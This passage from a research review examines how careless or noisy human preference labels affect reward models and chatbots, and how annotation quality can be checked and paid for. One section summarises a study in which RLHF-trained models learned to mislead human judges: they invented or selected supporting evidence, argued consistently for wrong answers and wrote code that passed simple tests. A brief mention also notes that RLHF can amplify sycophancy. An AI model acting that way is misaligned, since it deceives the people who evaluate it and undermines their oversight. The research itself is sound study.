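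The correction barely changed the ranking, and no two related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, which keeps the overall order stable.

### Which assumptions matter most

The identification result needs the weakest assumptions, because it requires only that three unknown quantities produce one observable quantity. A more realistic model with more unknowns would make identification harder. The exact label counts depend more on the model, because they assume no defaults and a known multiplier.

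The reversal happens only if annotators as a group notice some kinds of difference much more readily than others. Differences between individual annotators aren't enough, although they can be large. Xing also analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle, and some people's choices were six times as sensitive to the difference as others'. But if a company assigns comparisons at random, every pair gets the same mix of attentive and careless annotators on average. Larger gaps then still produce larger majorities, and with equal numbers of labels the fitted ranking stays correct.

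The missed factual errors and skipped endings make that plausible for chatbot answers. But nobody has measured attention multipliers for different kinds of chatbot comparison, so it isn't known how often they differ enough to reverse a ranking.

All of this also assumes that annotators would agree on the rewards if they paid full attention, which isn't true when they want different things.

The multiplier also can't be negative, so without a default, skimming can weaken a preference for the better response but never reverse it. If an annotator misses a late error and prefers the response that contains it, the model can represent this only through the default. The default may therefore matter more than the multiplier for misleading answers, but Xing's theory covers the default's source and size in much less detail.

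## What unreliable labels do to reward models and chatbots

Theory can show how careless labels might distort a reward model, but not how much they harm real models. To measure the harm, researchers take an existing dataset, deliberately corrupt some of its labels, and compare models trained on the corrupted and original versions.

### Flipping labels at random

Wu, who also tested whether people notice when a page misreports their choice, trained two reward models on 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic. One had 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the other had 2 billion. Before each run, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the comparisons. Swapping 10% is equivalent to having annotators guess on 20%.

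Wu then tested the models on 8,552 other comparisons with their original labels. The average margin by which the chosen response outscored the rejected one halved when about 16% of the training labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response got the higher score, fell much more slowly.

The second column of this table is a calculation, not one of Wu's results. It gives the gap a reward model would learn, with enough data, for a pair where 75% of annotators choose the better response. The other columns describe Wu's smaller model.

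| Labels flipped | Learned gap (calculated) | Accuracy lost | Verdicts that differ from the clean model's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.10 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 20% | 0.62 | 2.5 points | – |
| 30% | 0.41 | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 points | 44% |

Randomly flipping labels pulls every split towards 50–50 but not past it, so a reward model's margins shrink before its rankings change. If 75% of annotators choose A, flipping 30% of the labels still leaves 60% for A. The reward model still ranks A first, but by a smaller margin. This happened with Wu's smaller model. The share of test pairs it ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost nothing as the flips increased, but confident mistakes didn't become more common.

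A halved margin is therefore less alarming than it sounds, since shrinking every gap by the same factor leaves the rankings unchanged. In a finite dataset, though, a smaller gap is easier to lose among estimation errors, and some pairs end up the wrong way round. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model changed its verdict on 11% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 6% of verdicts went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. (Two models trained on clean labels would probably disagree on some pairs too.)

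Errors in the test labels also make the damage look smaller than it is. If a quarter of those labels are wrong at random, a real loss of 1.8 points shows up as 0.9.

The training labels contained errors before Wu flipped any. Wu puts the existing error rate at 10–15%, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for the same dataset. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 25% if both groups were equally accurate, and 37% if the researchers were never wrong. Differences of taste count as errors in all of these figures.

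Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise, but this is hard to conclude from two models that also differed in design and training settings. In theory, the margin should halve before more than 25% of labels are flipped. The larger model's margin didn't halve until 33% were flipped, which needs some other explanation, such as training that stopped before the model's scores reached their full size.

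### How much noise can training tolerate?

The best-known claim that reward models tolerate wrong labels comes from Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with up to 7 billion parameters. They reported that performance was unaffected until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels. Like Wu, they found that the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 but didn't reverse.

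The paper's own table is less reassuring. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, but random guessing would also keep much of it. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, guessing, which is right 50% of the time, keeps 71% of that. A model that keeps 79% has fallen to 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. The model that kept only 79% was trained on Anthropic's data and was one of the largest, which also counts against the idea that size protects a reward model from noise.

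A drop in accuracy is more informative as a share of the model's advantage over guessing. Wu's smaller model lost about 14% of that advantage with 20% of labels flipped and 26% with 30% flipped. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar loss for a reward model with 8 billion parameters, which lost a quarter of its advantage when half of its training labels were random. That is roughly like flipping a quarter of the labels. The model's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7%.

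Some reward model designs appear to be less affected by wrong labels. *PaTaRM* (2025) compares an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with one that assesses responses against written criteria. With 10–20% of labels flipped, the ordinary model's best performance declined steadily, while the other model's improved slightly. The paper suggests that mild noise stops the criteria-based model from settling on superficial patterns. At 50%, the ordinary model did no better than guessing, and the other did much better. Labels flipped half the time contain no information about which response is better, so any remaining skill must come from abilities the underlying language model already had.

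Noise also affects the finished chatbot. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used DPO to train a small model on summaries and dialogue. They measured how often its answers beat those it gave before this training (its win rate). Below 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points, but above 40% it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The training still helped slightly at 45% noise and did harm at 50%.

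These percentages aren't directly comparable with Wu's. Gao and colleagues generated all their labels with a "gold" reward model, so 30% noise means 30% of the labels were wrong in total. Wu's 30% was added to whatever errors the annotators had already made.

More data can make up for random noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels, a third of them wrong, and found the same overall trend as with perfect labels, though the fit was a little looser. It suggests that more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out.

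### Mistakes on close pairs

Annotators probably guess most often when two responses are close in quality. To imitate this, Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins and, for comparison, on the 30% with the largest. Flipping the close pairs reduced the average margin to nearly zero in both models and changed 40% of the smaller model's verdicts, almost as many as random labels did. Flipping the clear pairs left the margin largely intact and changed 23% of the smaller model's verdicts.

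The Bradley-Terry model predicts the opposite. If 55% of annotators choose A, reversing the labels changes the log-odds from 0.2 to −0.2, which hardly matters. If 90% choose A, it changes them from 2.2 to −2.2, which teaches the reward model to strongly prefer the response that most annotators rejected.

Two other experiments conflict with Wu's result. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences hurt its reward model, and that reversing those labels improved it, presumably because many had been wrong. Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise, including one that falls mainly on close pairs, and found no significant difference between them at the same overall rate.

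Wu's result therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Even if it holds up, it overstates the effect of guessing, because Wu reversed every label in the selected group, while an annotator who guesses reverses only about half.

### Choosing the best of 64 responses

A reward model's scores are useful only if following them leads to better answers. To test this, Wu used a language model to generate 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Wu then selected the response that each damaged reward model scored highest among the first 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to all 64, and used the reward model trained on unflipped labels to assess the quality of the selected responses.

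When the reward model was trained on clean labels, using it to choose from 64 responses raised the judge's score by 0.335 on average. With half of the labels flipped, the gain was close to zero, so its choices were no better than random picks. But the scores it gave its picks still rose as the number of responses increased, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two, even if the numbers are meaningless. A developer who watched only those scores would think the answers were improving.

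The judge in this test was trained on labels from the same annotators as the damaged models, so it would favour long, friendly and wrong answers if the original labels did. The experiment therefore measures how far flipped labels move a reward model away from the original labels, not whether those labels were right. Gao and colleagues' gold judge has the same limitation. Wu's test also leaves out reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot in response to the scores and can expose weaknesses in the reward model that don't appear among 64 ordinary responses.

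### Shortcuts that more labels don't remove

Random mistakes average out over many labels, but a bias that annotators share doesn't. Suppose response A is better but shorter, and annotators prefer longer responses so strongly that only 45% choose A. With about 100 labels, the majority will favour the wrong response 84% of the time. With 1,000 labels, it almost always will. If random guessing had instead left 55% choosing A, the majority would have favoured A at the same rates.

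Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the most authoritative responses. A reward model trained on judgements like these could also learn to score a confident tone highly.

A reward model's bias toward long answers doesn't prove that annotators preferred them. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels flipped. Wu flipped labels at random, so the flips can't have taught the model that longer is better. More likely, length is easy to learn from a few reliable labels, while subtler qualities such as accuracy take many more, so noise interferes with those first.

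Wu also reports that the correlation reached 0.39 when half of the labels were flipped, but this is a rank correlation and the 0.16 is not. On the measure used for the 0.16, the correlation fell back to 0.15. Flipping half of the labels made them pure noise, so any remaining ordering by length must come from the model's starting state or the training process.

Researchers can try to estimate which labels a shortcut has affected. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulates flipped labels, with the chance of a flip depending on features of the response pair, including length. Standard DPO was among the methods that lost accuracy fastest, while a version that estimated each label's chance of being flipped did best. The researchers could check those estimates because they knew which labels they had flipped. Real labels are harder to check, because an annotator who picks the longer answer out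 of laziness gives the same label as one who picks it for being thorough.

Training only on clear-cut pairs isn't a safe solution either. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, when the model trained on only the strongest preferences, the training loss quickly fell to zero and the model learned surface patterns. If the better response in every pair is also longer and tidier, a reward model can fit the labels using length and tidiness alone.

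### Do reward models neglect the prompt?

A response can only be good or bad as an answer to something, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would have a serious flaw. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, looked for this in a reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's data. They removed more and more of the prompt, starting from the beginning, and measured how often the model still agreed with the annotators:

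| Share of the prompt removed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that the model relies mostly on the response. The test shows that the model makes little use of the earlier conversation, but it is weaker evidence about the user's latest question, which is often in the last tenth of the conversation. Their own analysis found that the text most relevant to judging a response tends to come near the end, and the steep drop at 97% suggests that the last few words matter a lot.

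A small loss of accuracy may also be reasonable, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and so are usually on topic. If one response is rude or garbled, an annotator could often pick the better one without seeing the prompt. Nobody has tested people on the same shortened prompts, so we don't know how much accuracy the model should have lost.

Their second measurement used attention weights, which determine how much each part of the text contributes to a language model's calculations and are unrelated to human attention. About three quarters of the weight went to special markers at the start and end of the prompt. Averaged over the layers in their chart, the prompt got about 15% and the response about 10%. These numbers don't support the claim that the model favoured the response over the prompt.

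Their most direct evidence is a few examples in which they edited the prompt so that a good response no longer suited it. The reward model still gave the response a high score, and in one case the score rose slightly, from 2.87 to 2.95.

The remedy, AttnRM, first has a language model mark the parts of the prompt that matter for judging the response. Training then encourages the reward model to give these parts more attention weight, spread fairly evenly over their words. On four sets of unfamiliar comparisons, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 60.7%. The researchers also trained chatbots with AttnRM and compared their answers with those of chatbots trained with the standard reward model. The improvement was clearest in summarisation, where the prompt contains the text to be summarised. Answers from chatbots trained with AttnRM won 62% of these comparisons and lost 29%.

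*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in mathematics. Using a reward model to pick the best of 16 solutions raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5%. Removing the question from the reward model's input lowered this only to 66.1%, perhaps because solutions often repeat the important parts of the question. Changing the numbers in the question affected the scores much more, so the reward model does compare the solution with the question when given both.

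Newer results also suggest that reward models score a response lower when it doesn't match the prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested reward models and AI judges of 0.6 to 72 billion parameters on responses paired with a random wrong prompt. On one dataset, scores fell by 1.2 to 4 standard deviations, and responses scored higher with the right prompt in 86–99% of cases. Scores from seven reward models still fell by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations when the wrong prompt was about a related task. These results are compatible with the edited examples, because changing one crucial detail in a prompt leaves most of the response looking suitable.

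None of these studies recorded what annotators read, so they can't show whether reward models neglect the prompt because annotators skim it. Dou and colleagues argue that models learn to disregard earlier text because the relevant text in the training data usually comes late in a conversation. The reward models that Xu and colleagues studied made little use of the question even though they were trained to predict whether solutions were correct, not which ones people preferred, so the pattern can arise without careless annotators. To test for a link, researchers could collect two sets of labels for the same comparisons, one of them from annotators who must first answer a question about the prompt, and train a reward model on each set.

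### Wrong answers that become more convincing

A chatbot trained with a flawed reward model may also give answers that are harder for people to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with two models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, while the other wrote short programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and were paid more for being right. The table shows how often they accepted wrong output as correct.

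| Task | Source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Judgements made without a time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. They learned to invent or select supporting evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tend to try.

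The judges made no less effort after RLHF. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540). But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words, which would take around 16 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Nobody could check an answer properly in three minutes, so the judges had to depend on the model's argument.

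Careless labelling doesn't obviously explain the training problem either. The first reward model learned from people who had no time limit and were told to do their best, and it led to almost the same increase as the Arena votes. The programming reward didn't come from labels. Wen and colleagues designed it to imitate how people check programs, after a pilot study in which participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with people's ratings was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's ratings.

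The programming result is the closest to a test of limited effort because it shows what a model learns when it only has to pass a superficial check. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. Today's automatic rewards could also lead to misleading mistakes if the tests behind them are too easy.

Wu, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) found that RLHF can amplify sycophancy when the preference labels are biased towards it. They also cite El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), who proved that uncorrected errors in the reward lead one common form of reinforcement learning to produce a worse final model. Neither result depends on annotators being inattentive, and even annotators who read every word may prefer responses that agree with them.

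## Ways to detect and encourage careful annotation

A developer can check annotators' work, pay them for careful work, redesign the task so that skimming is harder, or give less weight to suspicious labels afterwards. Researchers have modeled checks and payments mathematically in some detail, but have tested little of this on people.

### Golden questions

A golden question is a comparison with a known answer, mixed in with the ordinary work. Liu and colleagues argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that the answer must be clear, because nobody can tell a careless answer from a thoughtful one when the choice is close. The question must also look like the other comparisons, so that annotators can't spot the checks and try hard only on those.

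A developer can use a reward model to find test questions for annotators. If the model gives a probability p that response A is better, its certainty is 2 × |p − ½|. The developer keeps the comparisons with the highest certainty, and experts can then remove bad questions. In most of the six datasets tested, the model's choice matched the existing label on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of comparisons. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) gives some independent support, since people agreed more about two responses when AI ratings clearly separated them.

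Liu and colleagues tested the method on 90 Prolific workers, who chose the safer response in nine comparisons from a public safety dataset. Two of the nine were checks. Half of the workers got golden questions that the reward model was almost certain about. The other half got the same two comparisons with an added line telling them which response to select. The table shows how often people matched the dataset's labels on the other seven comparisons:

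| Type of check | Passed both checks | Failed at least one | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The golden questions separated good annotators from poor ones better than the explicit instructions did, but the evidence is weak. With 45 people in each group and seven comparisons per person, the four-point advantage has a standard error of about five points. The explicit instructions may also have confused people. One was to select a reply explaining how to make an ex feel bad on social media, although the main task was to choose the safer reply, so a careful annotator could fail the check by following the main instructions.

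The other seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers, so the trial doesn't show whether golden questions predict accuracy on close calls. Two golden questions would also be too few in real work, because someone clicking at random gets both right a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens to a hundred, partly because annotators can game a small set.

### Asking the same question twice

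Preference comparisons often have no right answer, so a company may prefer to check whether annotators agree with themselves. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues propose having annotators label a random subset of their comparisons a second time without being told. Liu and colleagues compare this with the usual practice of having an expert review a sample.

Both checks lead to the same formula under the coin-flip model. If an annotator has a careful share of t, and a fully careful annotator would match the check with probability a, then

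expected agreement = 0.5 + t × (a − 0.5)

For expert review, a is how often a careful annotator agrees with the expert. For repeated comparisons, it is how often a careful annotator gives the same label again. The next table uses the formula to estimate how many checks a company needs to tell a careful share of 0.8 from one of 1, with a 5% risk of error in each direction:

| How often a fully careful annotator matches the check | Checks needed per annotator |
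| --- | --- |
| 100% | 29 |
| 95% | about 110 |
| 90% | about 200 |
| 75% | about 860 |
| 68% | about 1,900 |
| 63% | about 3,800 |

Expert review works poorly because careful annotators often disagree with experts. Liu and colleagues calculate that even an ideal test, given the share of people who prefer each response, would need 100 to 500 checks on three of their four datasets. If each annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, that is so much checking that the experts could reasonably do the labelling themselves.

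Repeated comparisons require far fewer checks if careful people nearly always make the same choice again. Liu and colleagues assume they do so 99% of the time in their main simulation of pay schemes, and as little as 90% in a sensitivity test. The only direct measurement on chatbot comparisons, in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, found 68% self-agreement. At that rate, about 1,900 checks would be needed. The measurement covered only ten people, but it is a reason to measure self-agreement before relying on it. Repeating close comparisons also reveals little about effort.

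The formula may, however, understate how easy careless annotators are to spot, because it assumes that an annotator who was careful the first time is careful the second time too. If lapses are independent, someone with a careful share of 0.8 would repeat 82% of labels, not 90%.

### Habits that pass the checks

Real annotators don't have to choose between full care and a coin flip. They can read part of each response, or follow a rule of thumb:

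| Habit | Obvious golden questions | Repeated comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicking at random on some comparisons | Caught, given enough checks | Caught, given enough checks |
| Always picking the longer response | Caught only where the shorter one is right | Passes |
| Reading only the start of each response | Usually passes | Usually passes |
| Always clicking on the left | Caught about half the time per question | Caught if the responses swap sides |

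Both golden questions in the Prolific trial were easy to answer from the opening sentences of the replies. In the one about the ex, one reply began by calling the idea nasty and the other began by explaining how to do it. A reward model used to find the most clear-cut comparisons will tend to pick questions like this, so an annotator who skips the ends of replies, as many in PreferRead did, can still answer every golden question correctly.

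A company could make golden questions harder by adding a serious error near the end of a good response, or by pairing a short correct answer with a long wrong one. An expert would have to write or review these questions, which makes them expensive, but the company could use them for a small share of its attention checks.

### Paying for care

Checks can also determine pay. Both papers by Liu and colleagues use what economists call a principal-agent model, in which a company hires someone whose effort it can't see:

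1. The company announces how pay will depend on the results of n checks.
2. The annotator chooses a careful share, weighing the expected pay against the effort.
3. The company runs the checks and pays what it promised.

If the company could see directly what share of the work annotators did carefully, it would pay just enough to make the desired level of care worthwhile for them. In practice, pay depends on the results of checks, which are partly luck. Annotators in the model dislike uncertain pay, so the company has to offer more on average to attract them. This extra cost shrinks as the number of checks grows, because luck then matters less.

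A linear contract pays in proportion to the results. Suppose a week's effort costs an annotator the equivalent of $20 × t², and careful people always repeat their labels. If the company pays $72 times the agreement rate, an annotator who doesn't mind risk will maximise

72 × (0.5 + 0.5t) − 20t²

which gives a careful share of 0.9. At $48, the best choice falls to 0.6. (The dollar amounts are invented.) The company can add or subtract a fixed sum without changing the annotator's choice.

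A bonus contract pays a base amount plus a single bonus for passing a threshold, such as 90 matches out of 100. This is simpler but encourages people to do just enough to be fairly sure of passing. As the number of checks grows, they can aim closer to the threshold, so some still miss the bonus in an unlucky week.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with n checks, the shortfall from the ideal is proportional to 1/n for the best linear contract and 1/√(n log n) for the best bonus contract. Going from 100 to 400 checks therefore cuts the shortfall by about 75% with linear pay and 56% with a bonus. No other contract can improve on the 1/n rate, although one might have a shortfall smaller by a constant factor. If annotators didn't mind risk, linear pay would reach the ideal with a single check.

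Better checks also need fewer repetitions. If the company wants 90% of annotation to be careful, a check that careful annotators match only 68% of the time needs roughly 30 times as many repetitions as one they match 99% of the time.

The theory unrealistically assumes that annotators can only choose how often to be careful. They can also adopt a fixed rule, such as always picking the longer response, which is the easiest way to earn full pay for consistency. A contract based only on repeated comparisons could therefore replace random errors with a shared bias.

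The two papers on contracts contain proofs and simulations but don't test their results on annotators. The golden-question trial offered everyone a bonus worth half the base pay, so it can't show whether the bonus improved anyone's work. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying people in studies of human-AI decision-making, warns that large bonuses may not lead to better work and recommends pilot studies. In the hotel-advertisement study, most workers failed the checks despite the extra pay for passing. A direct test would assign annotators at random to flat pay, a bonus or linear pay, then compare their accuracy on golden questions that they couldn't recognise.

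### Highlighting and giving reasons

Annotators can also be given a task that requires reading. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators to highlight passages they liked or disliked in two long responses, tick the reasons, and then choose the better response. This took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 seconds for the choice alone. The difference was probably small because annotators had to read a difficult question and two long responses in either case.

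A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained a chatbot to prefer each new version to the one before. Human judges gave this chatbot an Elo score (a rating based on wins and losses) of 1634, compared with 1465 for one trained on the plain choices. That gap corresponds to winning about 73% of the time, but its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points. Much of the gain may also come from the rewritten answers, and the higher-scoring chatbot was trained on 1,303 pairs, compared with only 277 for the other.

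The study doesn't show that highlighting made people read more carefully. Annotators agreed only moderately on which response was better (a kappa of 0.47) and hardly at all on which passages to highlight. Highlights could still help a company detect inattention, for example by checking whether an annotator ever marks anything in the second half of a response.

Full explanations take much longer. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people took about 57 seconds to make a judgement and another 275 to 309 seconds to explain it aloud afterwards, so each comparison took about six times as long. A label's information grows roughly with the square of the share of judgements made carefully, so raising that share from 0.7 to 1 only doubles it. Requiring explanations for every comparison would therefore be an inefficient way to increase care unless annotators were careful less than about 40% of the time. Explanations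 make more sense for a small sample, or when the developer wants the explanations themselves.

The reasons annotators give for their choices are also weak evidence that they were careful. In the experiment on choice blindness, people sometimes gave specific reasons for a choice they hadn't made. De Langis and colleagues found that the link between the reasons annotators ticked and their agreement wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

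### Comprehension questions and ties

Some teams test annotators' understanding directly. The interface in *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) requires workers to pass a quiz on the criteria, then judge each turn of a conversation before judging the whole. It also includes hidden tests, and the researchers excluded workers who agreed with experts on fewer than 30% of them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) mixed two comprehension checks into every 20 annotations. Neither paper reports comparing the task with and without these features, so their effect is unknown. A quiz on the criteria also can't show whether someone has read a particular prompt, which would require a question about the prompt itself.

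An "about equal" option lets annotators avoid guessing when they see no difference. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, 10% prefer B and 30% see no difference. If the last group has to choose and does so at random, A gets 75% of the labels, and the reward model learns a reward gap of 1.1 between A and B. Leaving that group out gives odds of 6 to 1 and a gap of 1.8. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows with theory and simulated data that forcing a choice distorts the learned strength of preference.

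People seem to use the tie option sensibly. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties in Arena votes were more common between chatbots closer in quality, with a median tie rate of 21% among the closest pairs. Paid annotators might also choose ties to finish sooner, but golden questions would catch anyone who called everything a tie.

### Help from AI

AI can check claims that an annotator would otherwise judge by how plausible they sound. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers, which people had to rate as accurate or not:

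| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI system with a search engine | 87.7% |
| AI, with people taking the cases it was unsure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People took over 280 sentences on which the AI was unsure. Without help they were right about 71% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI. (The researchers chose the cut-off for "unsure" using the same sentences, which probably flatters the combined result a little.)

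Search results and quotations improved people's ratings, while showing the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation led them to rely on the AI too much. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. This is a concern for professional annotators, who get much more practice than participants in a short study.

These results apply best to comparisons decided by a factual error, because preferences often have no right answer. The closest evidence on overall preference comes from *DxHF*, where the page that splits responses into claims raised accuracy by about five percentage points. In a follow-up with 36 people, accuracy fell by one to four points when either the lines between similar claims or the shading was removed, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. One participant in the main study warned that the layout may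 lead people to analyse the separate claims and never read the response as a whole.

### Estimating who is reliable

When several people have labelled the same comparisons, a developer can estimate how reliable each person is. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this with RGPO, a method that builds on a statistical technique from 1979.

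RGPO assumes that every comparison has a hidden true label, which is A, B or a tie. It models each annotator with a table of probabilities, such as how often they choose A when the true label is B. It then alternates between estimating the true labels from those tables and updating the tables from the estimated labels, until the estimates settle.

Here is a simplified example without ties. One annotator, who is right 90% of the time, chooses A, and two others, who are right 60% of the time, choose B. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, the relative probabilities are

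A: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

B: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

So A has an 80% chance of being the true label, although it lost the vote.

RGPO drops the comparisons it considers ties and weights the rest by how strongly reliable annotators agree. The weighting is mild, since no remaining comparison can get a weight below 0.5. At the setting that Huang and colleagues compare with other ways of scaling, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split among equally reliable annotators gets 0.51.

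The researchers added RGPO to DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares the chatbot's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. Before this training, Llama scored 30.3% and Qwen 49.1%.

| Dataset and method | Llama 3 8B | With RGPO | Qwen2.5 7B | With RGPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
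| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 55.8% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8% | 31.8% | 44.3% | 46.4% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6% | 40.3% | 31.0% | 38.5% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7% | 38.8% | 47.6% | 48.2% |

RGPO helped in all twelve cases, and eight of the gains were statistically significant. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions, it helped in ten of twelve. The largest gains came where ordinary training had gone badly wrong, as with SimPO on HelpSteer2. Qwen still did worse after training on HelpSteer2 than before, with or without RGPO.

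It is less clear that the gains come from knowing which annotators are reliable. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% for a simple vote, so it also discarded many more contested pairs. When Huang and colleagues kept the estimated labels but removed the weighting, Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref still scored 37.5%, so most of the gain came from choosing labels and dropping pairs. Dropping the pairs that annotators felt least sure about raised the score only to 36.1%. A closer control would drop the same number of pairs based on split votes alone.

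The HelpSteer2 dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so RGPO treated everyone who gave the first listed rating as one person, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. Huang and colleagues argue that these made-up annotators still capture real differences in how people rate. But if the method works with them, much of its benefit may come from removing contested comparisons.

All such methods measure reliability by agreement with other annotators. If three of four annotators miss an error at the end of a response, the method treats the one who found it as less reliable and gives that person's later labels less weight. Adding a few golden questions, which have known answers, with errors near the end of the response would provide some evidence of who reads to the end that doesn't depend on agreement.

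Most datasets have only one label per comparison, which makes mistakes harder to detect. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adjusts a label's weight only when the label contradicts the ranking given by the model being trained. With 10–30% of labels flipped, judges preferred the chatbot trained this way to one trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. But the paper also proves that one label per comparison is enough to identify mistakes only when the gap between the responses is very large, and the required gap grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

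### The risk of removing minority views

An annotator who often disagrees with the others may be careless or have different preferences. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives, particularly on questions such as what counts as toxic. It adds that teams can raise their agreement statistics by removing people who disagree. *NUTMEG* (2025) makes a similar point about models of annotator competence, which treat the consensus as correct.

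In the ibuprofen example, suppose both answers are accurate, three annotators prefer the shorter one and a fourth prefers the warmer one. If the first three have reliability scores of 0.9 and the fourth has 0.5 because of similar past disagreements, the fourth annotator's share of the vote falls from 25% to 16%. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering can also change verdicts on harm, although their figures are hard to interpret.

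Some disagreement between annotators appears to have little to do with inattention. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined annotators who had labelled social media posts as hateful or merely offensive and highlighted the words that justified their label. Those who disagreed about a label had highlighted much the same words (an average overlap of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), as had those who agreed (0.57). They had noticed the same things but judged differently what counts as hateful. This is harder to show for chatbot answers, because two people can highlight the same opening paragraph without either having read the end.

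Defenders of quality control reply that it doesn't have to punish disagreement. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, which comes from inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experience. Developers should reduce the noise and record the disagreement. Repeated comparisons fit this approach because someone with unusual but stable tastes can pass by answering consistently. Golden questions also fit if they test facts rather than taste.

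Other researchers change how the labels are analyzed statistically. NUTMEG accounts for annotators' subpopulations, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how much they agree with each other and models each group's view. Grouping by agreement could treat careless work as a shared view, because annotators who all pick the longer response would also form a group.

Keeping minority labels doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will reflect them. A single reward model trained on a 75–25 split still favours the majority's answer, and the chatbot will tend to give that answer to everyone. The minority benefits only if the developer uses the labels differently, for instance by training separate reward models or letting users choose a style.

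A company can reduce the conflict by deciding whom to exclude based on evidence of whether they read the responses. An annotator who never scrolls to the end of long responses and fails golden questions where the error comes late in the response is a good candidate for retraining or removal, even if their labels usually match the majority. Annotators who pass those tests should stay, no matter how often they disagree with everyone else.
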